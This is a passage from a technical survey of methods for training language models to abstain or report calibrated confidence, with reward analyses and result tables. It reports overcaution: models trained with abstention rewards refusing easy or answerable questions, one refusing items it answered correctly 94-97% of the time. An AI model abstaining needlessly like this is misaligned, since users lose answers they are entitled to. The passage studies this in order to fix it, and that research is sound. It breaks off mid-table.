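In another test, Chuang and colleagues removed the correct option from half of the multiple-choice questions. The training data contained no such questions, yet the confidence token still separated them from the intact ones better than the other scores did. Transfer between benchmarks was weaker. Llama3-8B had to pass on 70% of MMLU questions when trained on OpenbookQA, against 39% when trained on MMLU itself. The gap was smaller for Mistral-7B, at 75% against 70%.

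### Paying differently for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Developers can also use rewards to teach a model to abstain, usually by saying "I don't know" rather than by producing a new token. The idea dates back to at least 2019, when Godin and colleagues proposed a three-way reward for question answering, according to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026). Most recent experiments use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model samples a group of answers to each question. Training favours answers that score above the group's average, with each answer's difference from that average divided by the spread of the group's rewards.

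In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above 0.5. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on the question-answering benchmark CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Training on correctness alone raised right answers further, to 60.3%, but the model almost never abstained and 39.5% of its responses were wrong.

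Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 increased abstentions from 24.0% to 33.7% of questions. Wrong answers fell by 3.6 percentage points and right answers by 6.1. Losing more right answers than wrong ones is roughly what this reward should produce, because it raises the threshold for answering from 0.5 to 0.75, and answers between those thresholds should be right 50% to 75% of the time.

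Other experiments found abstention that no threshold justifies. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models with the same 1, 0, −1 reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.0% of the questions and attempted only 17.0%. The same model trained on correctness alone answered 37.0% correctly, so on at least 20% of all questions, the first version abstained where the second answered correctly.

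Gao and colleagues trace this to the makeup of the groups. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer, so abstaining always earns an above-average reward in those groups. They outnumber the groups in which the model learns to answer, so abstention spreads. In runs with small batches, the model soon abstained on everything. Learning then stopped because every sample in a group earned the same reward.

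Their remedy is to pay for an abstention only if no sample in the group was right, and to penalize it like a wrong answer otherwise. A first training stage mixes this reward with a plain correctness reward, and the second uses it alone. Results for Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions:

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Correctness reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
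| 1, 0, −1 reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL recovers many of the lost answers, but its test of whether the model can answer a question is lenient. If the model gets a question right one time in ten, a group of eight samples has a 57% chance of including at least one right answer. When it does, the reward scores an abstention the same as an error, so a developer can't use this method to set a threshold of 0.75.

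Some designs adjust the reward for abstaining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets it to one minus the model's estimated chance of success, with a correction when the model refuses too much or too little. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an openly uncertain one. A model could get the maximum reward by never answering, but it stays useful because training changes its behaviour only a little. Qwen3-8B went from rarely abstaining to abstaining on 55.2% of PopQA questions, while its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

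Che and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration of needless abstention. They restricted the first token of each response to either an answer token or a refusal token, so that they could read the exact probability of answering. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions in which answering everything would lose points on average. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they switched off the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000, so the signal from the hard questions had caused the model to refuse easy ones.

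Che and colleagues prove that the penalty developers usually add for drifting away from the original model does not stop this slide toward abstention. The probability of answering is $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a learned score and $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. The gradients of the reward and the penalty with respect to $v$ both contain the factor $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$. At an answering probability of 0.001, this factor is also about 0.001, so both gradients are too small to bring the model back quickly. A 7-billion-parameter model did recover, but only after about 6,000 steps.

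GRPO's division by the spread causes another problem. When answers become rare, a group of $G$ samples contains at most one answer, with reward $r$, among $G-1$ abstentions worth 0. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, that answer's score is

$$\frac{r - r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \pm\sqrt{G-1}$$

A developer who sets the penalty for errors at 4.5 points wants a threshold of 0.82, but training in this regime pushes the model toward 0.5 because the size of $r$ cancels out.

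Che and colleagues built their mixtures to trigger the collapse, and they tested only Qwen2.5 models. Wei and colleagues' data probably didn't meet the condition that answering every question loses points. To fix the collapse, Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question, training a confidence report alongside the answers, and applying the threshold only when the model is in use.

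### CREDO: two tokens trained by regression

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, follow the same principle with a pair of reserved tokens, inside RLVR. In their method, CREDO, the model writes an answer, then a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and then fills a confidence slot. At that slot a program compares the logits of two tokens, H for high and L for low:

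$$c = \frac{e^{z_H}}{e^{z_H}+e^{z_L}} = \sigma(z_H - z_L)$$

Self-REF uses the same formula, but Chuang and colleagues trained on answers they had collected beforehand, while CREDO uses answers the model generates during training.

Fan and colleagues argue that a confidence written as a number has two built-in costs. The first is variance. If the model samples a number $\hat q$ with mean $\bar q$ and variance $v$, then for any target $\tau$

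$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat q - \tau)^2] = (\bar q - \tau)^2 + v$$

The model from the first section puts 0.5 on "9", 0.3 on "6" and 0.2 on "2". If the digits are read as tenths, the mean is 0.67 and the variance is 0.072, so sampling adds 0.072 to the expected Brier score compared with reporting the mean. A model can avoid this increase by always writing the same number in the same situation. It could still use different numbers in different situations, but the trained models used only a handful of values and often gave the same ones to right and wrong answers.

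The other cost concerns the gradient. Suppose the answer is wrong and the model wrote "0.9". The reward makes "0.9" less likely next time, but it doesn't indicate that 0.3 would have been better and 0.95 worse. The model has to sample those numbers too to find out. A computed $c$ varies smoothly with the weights, so calculus gives the direction and size of the correction directly:

$$\nabla (c-\tau)^2 = 2(c-\tau)\,c(1-c)\,\nabla(z_H - z_L)$$

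The factor $c(1-c)$ is a weakness that the comparison with sampled numbers leaves out. The same kind of factor causes the collapse in Che and colleagues' experiment. If the answer is wrong and $c$ is 0.99, the multiplier on $\nabla(z_H - z_L)$ is about 0.02, compared with 0.25 at $c = 0.5$, so the most overconfident readings get the weakest correction.

The target isn't simply whether the answer was right. CREDO averages that 1 or 0 with the share of right answers among all eight attempts at the question, which makes the target less noisy. Fan and colleagues prove that the best readout is then

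$$c^* = 0.5625\,\mu + 0.4375\,p(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the chance that this particular answer is right and $p(x)$ the model's average success on the question. If the model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts but this attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the best readout is about 47%. By design, then, a perfectly trained CREDO model would understate how much better some attempts are than others.

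The ordinary RLVR reward still trains the answer. A separate reward, based on how close $c$ is to the target, applies only to the analysis text, so a model can't increase this reward by answering badly on purpose. CREDO also uses $c$ to give confident errors and unexpected successes more weight in training.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either 9,500 mathematics problems or 9,500 programming problems, with three random seeds each. They compared CREDO with plain GRPO and with RLCR and DCPO, two methods that train a stated confidence. Each cell below gives accuracy, then ECE.

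| Trained on | Tested on | CREDO | RLCR | DCPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 75.2% / 0.103 | 68.2% / 0.159 | 72.2% / 0.217 | 70.6% / 0.199 |
| Code | Code | 60.0% / 0.064 | 55.3% / 0.075 | 57.6% / 0.153 | 58.1% / 0.182 |
| Code | Mathematics | 56.0% / 0.117 | 51.5% / 0.170 | 54.8% / 0.205 | 56.4% / 0.335 |
| Mathematics | Code | 50.4% / 0.138 | 50.2% / 0.228 | 50.8% / 0.330 | 49.5% / 0.315 |

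CREDO has the lowest ECE in every row, though its lead over RLCR on code is within the variation between seeds. The lead is larger on the domain the model didn't train on, but the accuracy gain disappears.

CREDO also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.933 in mathematics against 0.775 to 0.848 for the confidence numbers the other models wrote. Using the same trained models, Fan and colleagues then averaged over the possible digits, weighted by probability, instead of sampling one. This alone raised the other models' AUROC in mathematics to between 0.852 and 0.864. On code, it raised DCPO's to 0.849, about the same as CREDO's 0.850. So part of CREDO's advantage comes from reading probabilities, which a program can do without a reserved token.

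The ablations used one seed. Without the calibration loss, ECE rose from 0.094 to 0.241 on mathematics and from 0.052 to 0.172 on code. AUROC fell much less, from 0.933 to 0.880 on mathematics and from 0.869 to 0.857 on code. The calibration loss mainly corrects the scale of the confidence, and a map fitted after training might have given some of the same improvement.

The calibration result is less sensitive to the weight on the calibration loss than the accuracy result is. ECE in mathematics stayed between 0.089 and 0.123 for every positive weight tested. Accuracy was 75.3% at the chosen weight but 71.5% and 70.8% at the neighbouring weights, no better than DCPO's 71.5% with the same seed.

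Two further comparisons help show whether the tokens themselves matter. Fan and colleagues applied the same regression to the digit average. By their own argument this should have worked, because the digit average is also computed and has an exact gradient, but ECE in mathematics was 0.251. They attribute this to a weaker training signal from the digits, but their propositions don't explain it. They also trained a separate auxiliary head on top of plain GRPO. In mathematics it came close to CREDO, with an AUROC of 0.902 and an ECE of 0.106, but it was clearly worse than CREDO on code, with 0.832 and 0.125. An overseer who can read hidden states might therefore get most of the benefit in mathematics without changing the vocabulary.

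CREDO clearly gives an overseer finer control. A threshold can only fall between two different confidence values, so a method that produces more distinct values offers more places to set one. In mathematics, CREDO produced 372 usable thresholds, against 15 for RLCR, 21 for GRPO and 22 for DCPO. On code it produced 932, against 10 to 17 for the other methods. DCPO gave half of all its code answers the same highest confidence value, so an overseer who wanted only the safest fifth could not pick them out. Of the most confident half of answers in mathematics, 98.6% of CREDO's were right, against 95.8% of DCPO's.

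### When another developer trains the model next

A developer who releases a model with a reserved token can't control how others fine-tune it. Cohen and colleagues present later fine-tuning as an advantage of their method, since the model will already have learned to express uncertainty, but their main benchmarks test the model directly after IDK-tuning. Fan and colleagues tested new questions by switching between mathematics and code, but they left the weights unchanged, so they didn't test the effect of further training.

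The closest evidence comes from a variant of KARL that Gao and colleagues trained with only the correctness reward in the first stage. The model stopped abstaining. The second stage rewarded abstention but couldn't restore it, because the model never produced an abstention to reward. A company that runs ordinary RLVR on a model trained to abstain could cause the same loss without noticing, since accuracy would go up.

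A computed confidence avoids this problem because the program can read $z_H - z_L$ whether or not the model would ever write H or L, and a developer could restart the regression at any time. But typical fine-tuning data contain neither token, so the readout can drift during fine-tuning, as can a probe fitted only once. The readout also depends on the slot, since changing the response format or dropping the analysis to save tokens changes the text from which the model computes $c$.

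## Training experiments: confidence stated in words and numbers

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage after each answer. The model was trained on addition and subtraction, and its percentages stayed moderately calibrated on other arithmetic. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude for a probability without this training. Because most of these models did not expose token probabilities, the paper compared the stated probabilities with agreement among ten sampled answers. The stated probabilities usually had a lower expected calibration error (ECE), often by half, and calibration improved further when the models gave several guesses before stating probabilities. The stated probabilities ranked answers by likely correctness only about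 as well as agreement did.

Later work found that asking a model for its confidence isn't enough, especially on hard questions. Wu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for its confidence on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. It solved 54% of them, with a calibration error of 0.43, roughly what it would get if it almost always claimed to be certain. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.75 and an AUROC of 0.53 for GPT-4.1-mini on school mathematics. Most recent experiments therefore train the model to state its confidence.

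### Fine-tuning on measured accuracy

SFT needs a target percentage for every answer, but a single answer is only right or wrong. Lin and colleagues used GPT-3's accuracy on each type of problem as the target for all its answers of that type. If GPT-3 gets few two-digit multiplications right, all its answers to such problems get a low target, including "10 × 10 = 100".

These labels teach the model how hard each type of problem is, and that knowledge transferred better to some questions than others. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the stated percentages had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.341 for a constant guess fitted to the training set. On multiplication and division, they scored 0.155, no better than the constant's 0.153, while the token probability of GPT-3's answer scored 0.104 without training. The model seemed able to write only percentages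 that had appeared in its training data.

Steyvers and colleagues set a separate confidence target for each question. They sampled ten answers to the question and measured the share that agreed with the most common one. Then they looked up how often answers with that much agreement were right. If seven of ten samples agree, and such answers are right half the time, the model learns to give the common answer with a confidence of about 0.50. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini this way on three benchmarks and tested it on new questions from each. They also trained a version on all three together and tested it on unfamiliar subjects.

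| Tested on | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), new | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine), new | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law), new | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

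Accuracy barely changed, as one would expect when the target answers are the model's own most common ones. The ranking improved on every new subject, but by less, and calibration on TruthfulQA got worse. Results for Llama-3.1-70B were broadly similar.

Converting agreement into accuracy affects only the scale. When Steyvers and colleagues used raw agreement as the label, AUROC was about the same, but ECE on the three training benchmarks rose to between 0.23 and 0.37. They also tested the effect of adding a small amount of random noise to the labels. The model used 81 different confidence values on TriviaQA with noise and only 12 without it, but AUROC across the training benchmarks was 0.76 with noise and 0.77 without. Noise gives an overseer more possible thresholds but doesn't improve the separation of right answers from wrong ones, so the number of distinct values is weak evidence that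 a readout is informative.

They also tested whether the skill of stating confidence carries over to a closely related task, in which the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. Training on either task alone did not improve the other. This suggests that training had not taught the model to put one internal estimate into words, since that estimate should have helped with both tasks. Training on both tasks together raised AUROC on the new subjects by a further 0.03 for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama, the joint training also improved the stated numbers but made the comparisons worse than training on comparisons alone.

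### A Brier loss over every possible number

Sampling ten answers to each training question costs time, and Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid it. Their model writes one answer and then a confidence from 0 to 100. At the position of that number, a program reads the probability $q_i$ of each possible value $i$, rescaled to add up to 1. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one, the loss is

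$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(a - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected loss is

$$p(1-p) + \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(\frac{i}{100} - p\right)^2$$

This is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to $p$. For $p = 0.667$, the best report is "67". The training data contain only right and wrong answers, never a 67, but the model gets the lowest loss across many similar questions by writing the percentage of answers that are right.

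The loss covers only the confidence number, so it doesn't reward the model for answering better or worse. Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents, which took four minutes on four graphics processors. The table shows ECE and AUROC before and after training, first on HotpotQA and then averaged over HotpotQA and four other benchmarks.

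| Model | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Five benchmarks: ECE | Five benchmarks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.686 → 0.718 | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.520 → 0.791 | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

Llama and Ministral became much better calibrated, but Qwen was still badly overconfident, even on the benchmark it trained on. Llama's skill did carry over to confidence stated in words. When the prompt asked for "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a number, the trained model's AUROC averaged 0.651, compared with 0.572 for the untrained model. Switching from numbers to words for one answer's confidence is evidently a smaller change than switching to comparing two questions.

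Li and colleagues also trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers. Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's internal states, so its ratings can only reflect how hard the question looks and how plausible the answer seems. A model that rates its own answers may rely on the same cues.

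### Rewarding the stated number

Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the confidence together, and it lets the model reason about its uncertainty before it states a confidence. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Brier-based reward from the theory section and called the method RLCR. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and finally a confidence. They used 20,000 HotpotQA questions and removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, so that some answers would be much less certain than others.

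| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other benchmarks: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR lost at most a point of accuracy and brought ECE on HotpotQA close to zero. That ECE makes the readout look better than it is, because reporting 62% for every answer would also bring ECE close to zero, with a Brier score of 0.235, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. On the other benchmarks, the ranking held up, but RLCR's ECE was 0.21, which is still large.

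The written analysis improved calibration less than the reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and the average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. When they told the RLVR model to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Wu and colleagues first tried stating thresholds in the prompt. When that failed, they turned to the same reward. They call the approach behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning because it aims to make a model's decisions to answer or abstain match its accuracy. They trained the small Qwen3-4B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In the table, "Correctness only" is the same model trained without the confidence reward. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins.

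| Model | Test | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | AIME 2024 | 70.5% | 0.877 | 0.223 |
| Brier-based reward | AIME 2024 | 75.5% | 0.955 | 0.032 |
| Correctness only | BeyondAIME | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 |
| Brier-based reward | BeyondAIME | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 |
| GPT-5, on request | BeyondAIME | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 |

A 4-billion-parameter model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did, although GPT-5 solved far more problems. The test sets are small, but the gap in AUROC is large.

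The claim that this skill transfers to other subjects needs more caution. On SimpleQA, which the model had not been trained for, its calibration error was 0.459, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451. But the small model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly. Stating 6% every time would have made it nearly perfectly calibrated and lowered its Brier score from 0.341 to about 0.055. Its AUROC is better evidence of transfer, since it rose from 0.561 to 0.704 after training.

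A long solution can be wrong at just one step, so Wu and colleagues also had the model state a confidence for each step of its final solution. The only label was whether the final answer was right, so they combined the step confidences into one number to compute the reward. Multiplying them lets individual steps stay overconfident, because ten steps at 80% give only 11% for the whole solution. Using the lowest step confidence instead pushes the model to give the weakest step a low confidence. When GPT-5 judged each step, the AUROC was 0.788 after training with the minimum and 0.741 with the product, up from 0.617 before training.

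### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

RLCR gives the whole response one reward, which can reinforce the wrong part of it. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, and the stated confidence is 5% in one and 90% in the others. The attempt with 5% confidence gets the highest reward, so training makes that whole response more likely, including its faulty reasoning.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) use separate rewards for the answer and the stated confidence. Their method, DCPO, updates the reasoning and answer tokens based on whether the answer is correct, and the confidence tokens based on how far the stated confidence is from a target. Like CREDO, DCPO sets the target by combining the correctness of the current attempt with the share of correct answers among all attempts at the question.

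They motivate the split with a proof that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration, but the proof holds fixed the accuracy that the confidence should match. Right answers tend to come with higher stated confidence, so making them more common raises the average confidence, which is the wrong direction for an overconfident model. But accuracy rises too. When training moves one percentage point of probability from wrong responses to right ones, accuracy rises by one point and average confidence by at most one point, usually much less, so in this simple setting the overconfidence can't grow. The results in the same work are consistent with this. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.4% to 57.4% and lowered the ECE of the stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.372. The support for separate rewards therefore comes from the misplaced credit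 and the experiments.

The confidence reward, $-|c - \text{target}|$, is also flawed because, as Tan and colleagues point out, it is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the two parts of the target have equal weight, and the model gets a question right 60% of the time but can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. The target is then 0.8 for a right attempt and 0.3 for a wrong one. The model gets the highest average reward by reporting the more common target, 0.8, although its true chance of being right is 0.6.

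The experiments still produced good results. All three rows below show results for Qwen3-8B trained on the same mathematics problems, and each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC for the stated confidence.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 88.0% / 0.105 / 0.475 | 40.0% / 0.515 / 0.556 | 28.3% / 0.593 / 0.568 |
| RLCR | 90.2% / 0.051 / 0.782 | 32.8% / 0.224 / 0.823 | 24.1% / 0.134 / 0.621 |
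| DCPO | 90.2% / 0.049 / 0.861 | 41.6% / 0.188 / 0.914 | 28.3% / 0.130 / 0.951 |

DCPO kept the accuracy that RLCR lost on the two harder tests. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. On programming problems, DCPO again matched the accuracy of ordinary training, while RLCR fell behind it on all three benchmarks.

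Other groups' reruns make the comparison between DCPO and RLCR less clear. In Fan and colleagues' mathematics tests for CREDO, shown in the previous section, DCPO was more accurate than RLCR but had a higher ECE. In the tests in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), DCPO was no more accurate than RLCR (64.7% against 65.3%) and had a lower ECE and a lower AUROC. Both methods had a much lower ECE in those tests than training on correctness alone. Which method is better seems to depend on the training set-up.

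### Why the numbers bunch together

Wang and colleagues measured the confidence that models state before any confidence training. They sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. All three models nearly always gave one of a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

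Qwen3-8B still used only a few different confidence values per question as it trained with RLCR, which includes a confidence reward. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise. A model can lower its ECE by shifting between those few values until its average confidence matches its average accuracy, without learning which answers are wrong. The effect also appears between test sets. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

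RLCR can improve the ranking, even though AUROC was flat during training and the confidence values stay concentrated. In the final tests by Wang and colleagues, the RLCR model had an average AUROC of 0.824 over eight mathematics benchmarks, against 0.719 for the untrained model.

The concentration persists partly because reinforcement learning changes rare choices slowly. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes the $i$-th confidence value, $\eta_i$ the logit behind it, $u_i$ the average reward for that value, and $\bar u = \sum_j \pi_j u_j$ the model's average reward. Then

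$$\frac{\partial \bar u}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

The update to a confidence value shrinks in proportion to the probability that the model writes it, however good the value is. Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, and the model writes "0.9" with probability 0.99 and "0.3" with probability 0.01. Under the Brier penalty, the average reward for "0.3" is 0.36 higher. The gradient on the logit for "0.3" is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.36 \approx 0.0036$. If the model wrote each value half the time, the gradient would be $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.36 = 0.09$, about 25 times as large.

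Real training estimates this gradient from samples, so it can also miss rare values. A value with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight responses, and the other groups provide no evidence that it would have earned a higher reward. GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, which the proof doesn't cover, can enlarge the update when a rare value appears, but it can't help with a value that the model never samples.

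ConfTuner avoids the sampling because its loss includes all 101 numbers, but its gradient contains the same factor $q_i$. That might partly explain why Qwen2.5 stayed so overconfident.

Wang and colleagues also calculate how much concentrating on a few confidence values can worsen the Brier score. If the model never writes a value within 0.2 of the true chance $p$, its expected Brier score is at least $p(1-p) + 0.04$.

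### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called CalibSFT, a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each training question and replace the confidence stated in each response with the average of the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, a right response gets 0.65 and a wrong one gets 0.15. Across the 50 responses, these targets still average 0.30, so they keep the overall confidence for the question correct while separating right responses from wrong ones.

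The model gets many questions right every time or wrong every time, so 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. Training on these would have replaced one concentration of confidence values with another. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues drew the same number of responses for every target value. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't imitate its own mistakes.

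| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: accuracy / AUROC / ECE | General questions: accuracy / AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% / 0.719 / 0.344 | 45.4% / 0.657 / 0.469 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% / 0.799 / 0.142 | 46.4% / 0.612 / 0.255 |
| RLCR | 65.3% / 0.824 / 0.145 | 44.0% / 0.694 / 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% / 0.863 / 0.086 | 45.7% / 0.713 / 0.182 |
| DCPO | 64.7% / 0.782 / 0.122 | 44.0% / 0.681 / 0.324 |
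| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% / 0.851 / 0.104 | 44.8% / 0.728 / 0.173 |

The extra CalibSFT stage improved AUROC and ECE for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. Used alone, it made the ranking worse on general questions, a type it had not trained on, so it prepares the model for reinforcement learning but can't replace it. Damani and colleagues had tried a smaller stage of this kind before RLCR, using 500 uncertainty analyses written by another model. It raised AUROC in mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, a drop that did not occur with CalibSFT.

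The results don't prove that the wider range of values caused the improvement. CalibSFT also trains the model on thousands of well-calibrated examples, which might have helped even with fewer distinct values. In the noise experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, a much wider range of values did not improve AUROC, which is another reason for doubt. The cases differ, though, because their method trains the model to copy fixed labels, so the model does not have to find better values by trying them.

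Coarse scales lose information. Wang and colleagues repeated CalibSFT and RLCR with the words "low", "medium" and "high" and got an AUROC of 0.796 in mathematics, compared with 0.863 with percentages. A developer who wants to show readers words could train on percentages and convert them afterwards.

### Stated confidence against its rivals

Stated confidence is practical because anyone who can read the answer can use it, and it requires only a single response. It may also draw on information in the model's reasoning, such as a remark that a needed document is missing. Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with three other readouts applied to the RLVR model's answers: a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the answers, a linear probe, and the average token probability of the answer. The table shows AUROC because a map fitted afterwards could correct the scale of any of the four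 readouts.

| Readout | Trained and tested on HotpotQA | Trained on HotpotQA, other tests | Trained and tested on mathematics | Trained on mathematics, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (RLCR) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Second model as judge | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Answer probability | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

On familiar questions, stated confidence had no clear advantage. The answer probability ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better, and the second model did much better in mathematics. On unfamiliar questions, stated confidence did best both times. A developer who has labelled questions from the intended use and access to the model's internals might therefore do as well or better with another readout. A developer who can't predict the questions has more reason to train the model to state its confidence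 as a number.

Wu and colleagues found mixed results when they compared stated confidence with the critic, the network that predicts the reward during training. On BeyondAIME, the critic had a calibration error of 0.061, compared with 0.177 for the stated number, and a similar AUROC. On SimpleQA, the critic's calibration error was higher (0.665 compared with 0.459), but so was its AUROC, slightly (0.734 compared with 0.704). The critic transferred less well to SimpleQA because its values were wrongly scaled, which a small labelled sample could fix.

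The single response is also longer with RLCR, averaging 249 tokens on HotpotQA against 92 for the RLVR model, mostly because of the written analysis. This still takes far less compute than sampling ten answers, but sampling can reveal inconsistencies that can't be seen in one stated confidence. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidence in each different answer. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often above it on unfamiliar benchmarks. The model can give 70% confidence for one answer and, on another run, 70% for an answer that contradicts it, and an overseer who sees only one of these runs can't detect the conflict.

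## Probing experiments: heads and linear probes on hidden states

Training a model to state its confidence changes the model. An engineer who can read the hidden states, which the model produces anyway, can instead compute a confidence from them without changing the model or its answers.

### Fitting a linear probe

The engineer samples answers to a set of training questions, labels each answer right or wrong, and saves the model's hidden state $h$ at a chosen token and layer. The probe has one weight for each number in $h$, plus a constant $b$, and $\sigma$ squashes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1:

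$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) $$

Software chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimize the log loss on the labels, and the engineer then tests the probe on questions that weren't used in training, preferably of a different kind. Most engineers also penalize large weights, because a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, enough for a regression to fit chance patterns in the training set.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, used this method on two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They fitted each probe to about 10,000 answers to TriviaQA questions, with a larger Qwen model grading the answers. They compared seven token positions and chose the last token before the answer. In the lighthouse example, this is the token just before "1874", so the hidden state reflects the question and the reasoning but not yet the answer.

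The probes use hidden states from layer 24 of 40 in Qwen and layer 20 of 34 in Ministral, chosen on held-out trivia questions. The Qwen probe is a logistic regression with 5,120 weights and a constant. Layers around 60–65% of the way through the network gave similar results, while probes near the output transferred less well to new questions. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network did not consistently improve results.

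### Heads with more parameters

An auxiliary head also estimates uncertainty from the model's hidden states, but it is more complex than a linear probe. It may have millions of parameters, combine information from many tokens, or be trained together with the model.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained a head to predict P(IK), the "probability that I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "knows" and 10 labelled "doesn't know", so the best prediction was two thirds. They also tried having the model write this probability as a percentage, but saw no major gain in early experiments. The table gives AUROC and Brier score for their 52-billion-parameter model.

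| Tested on | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
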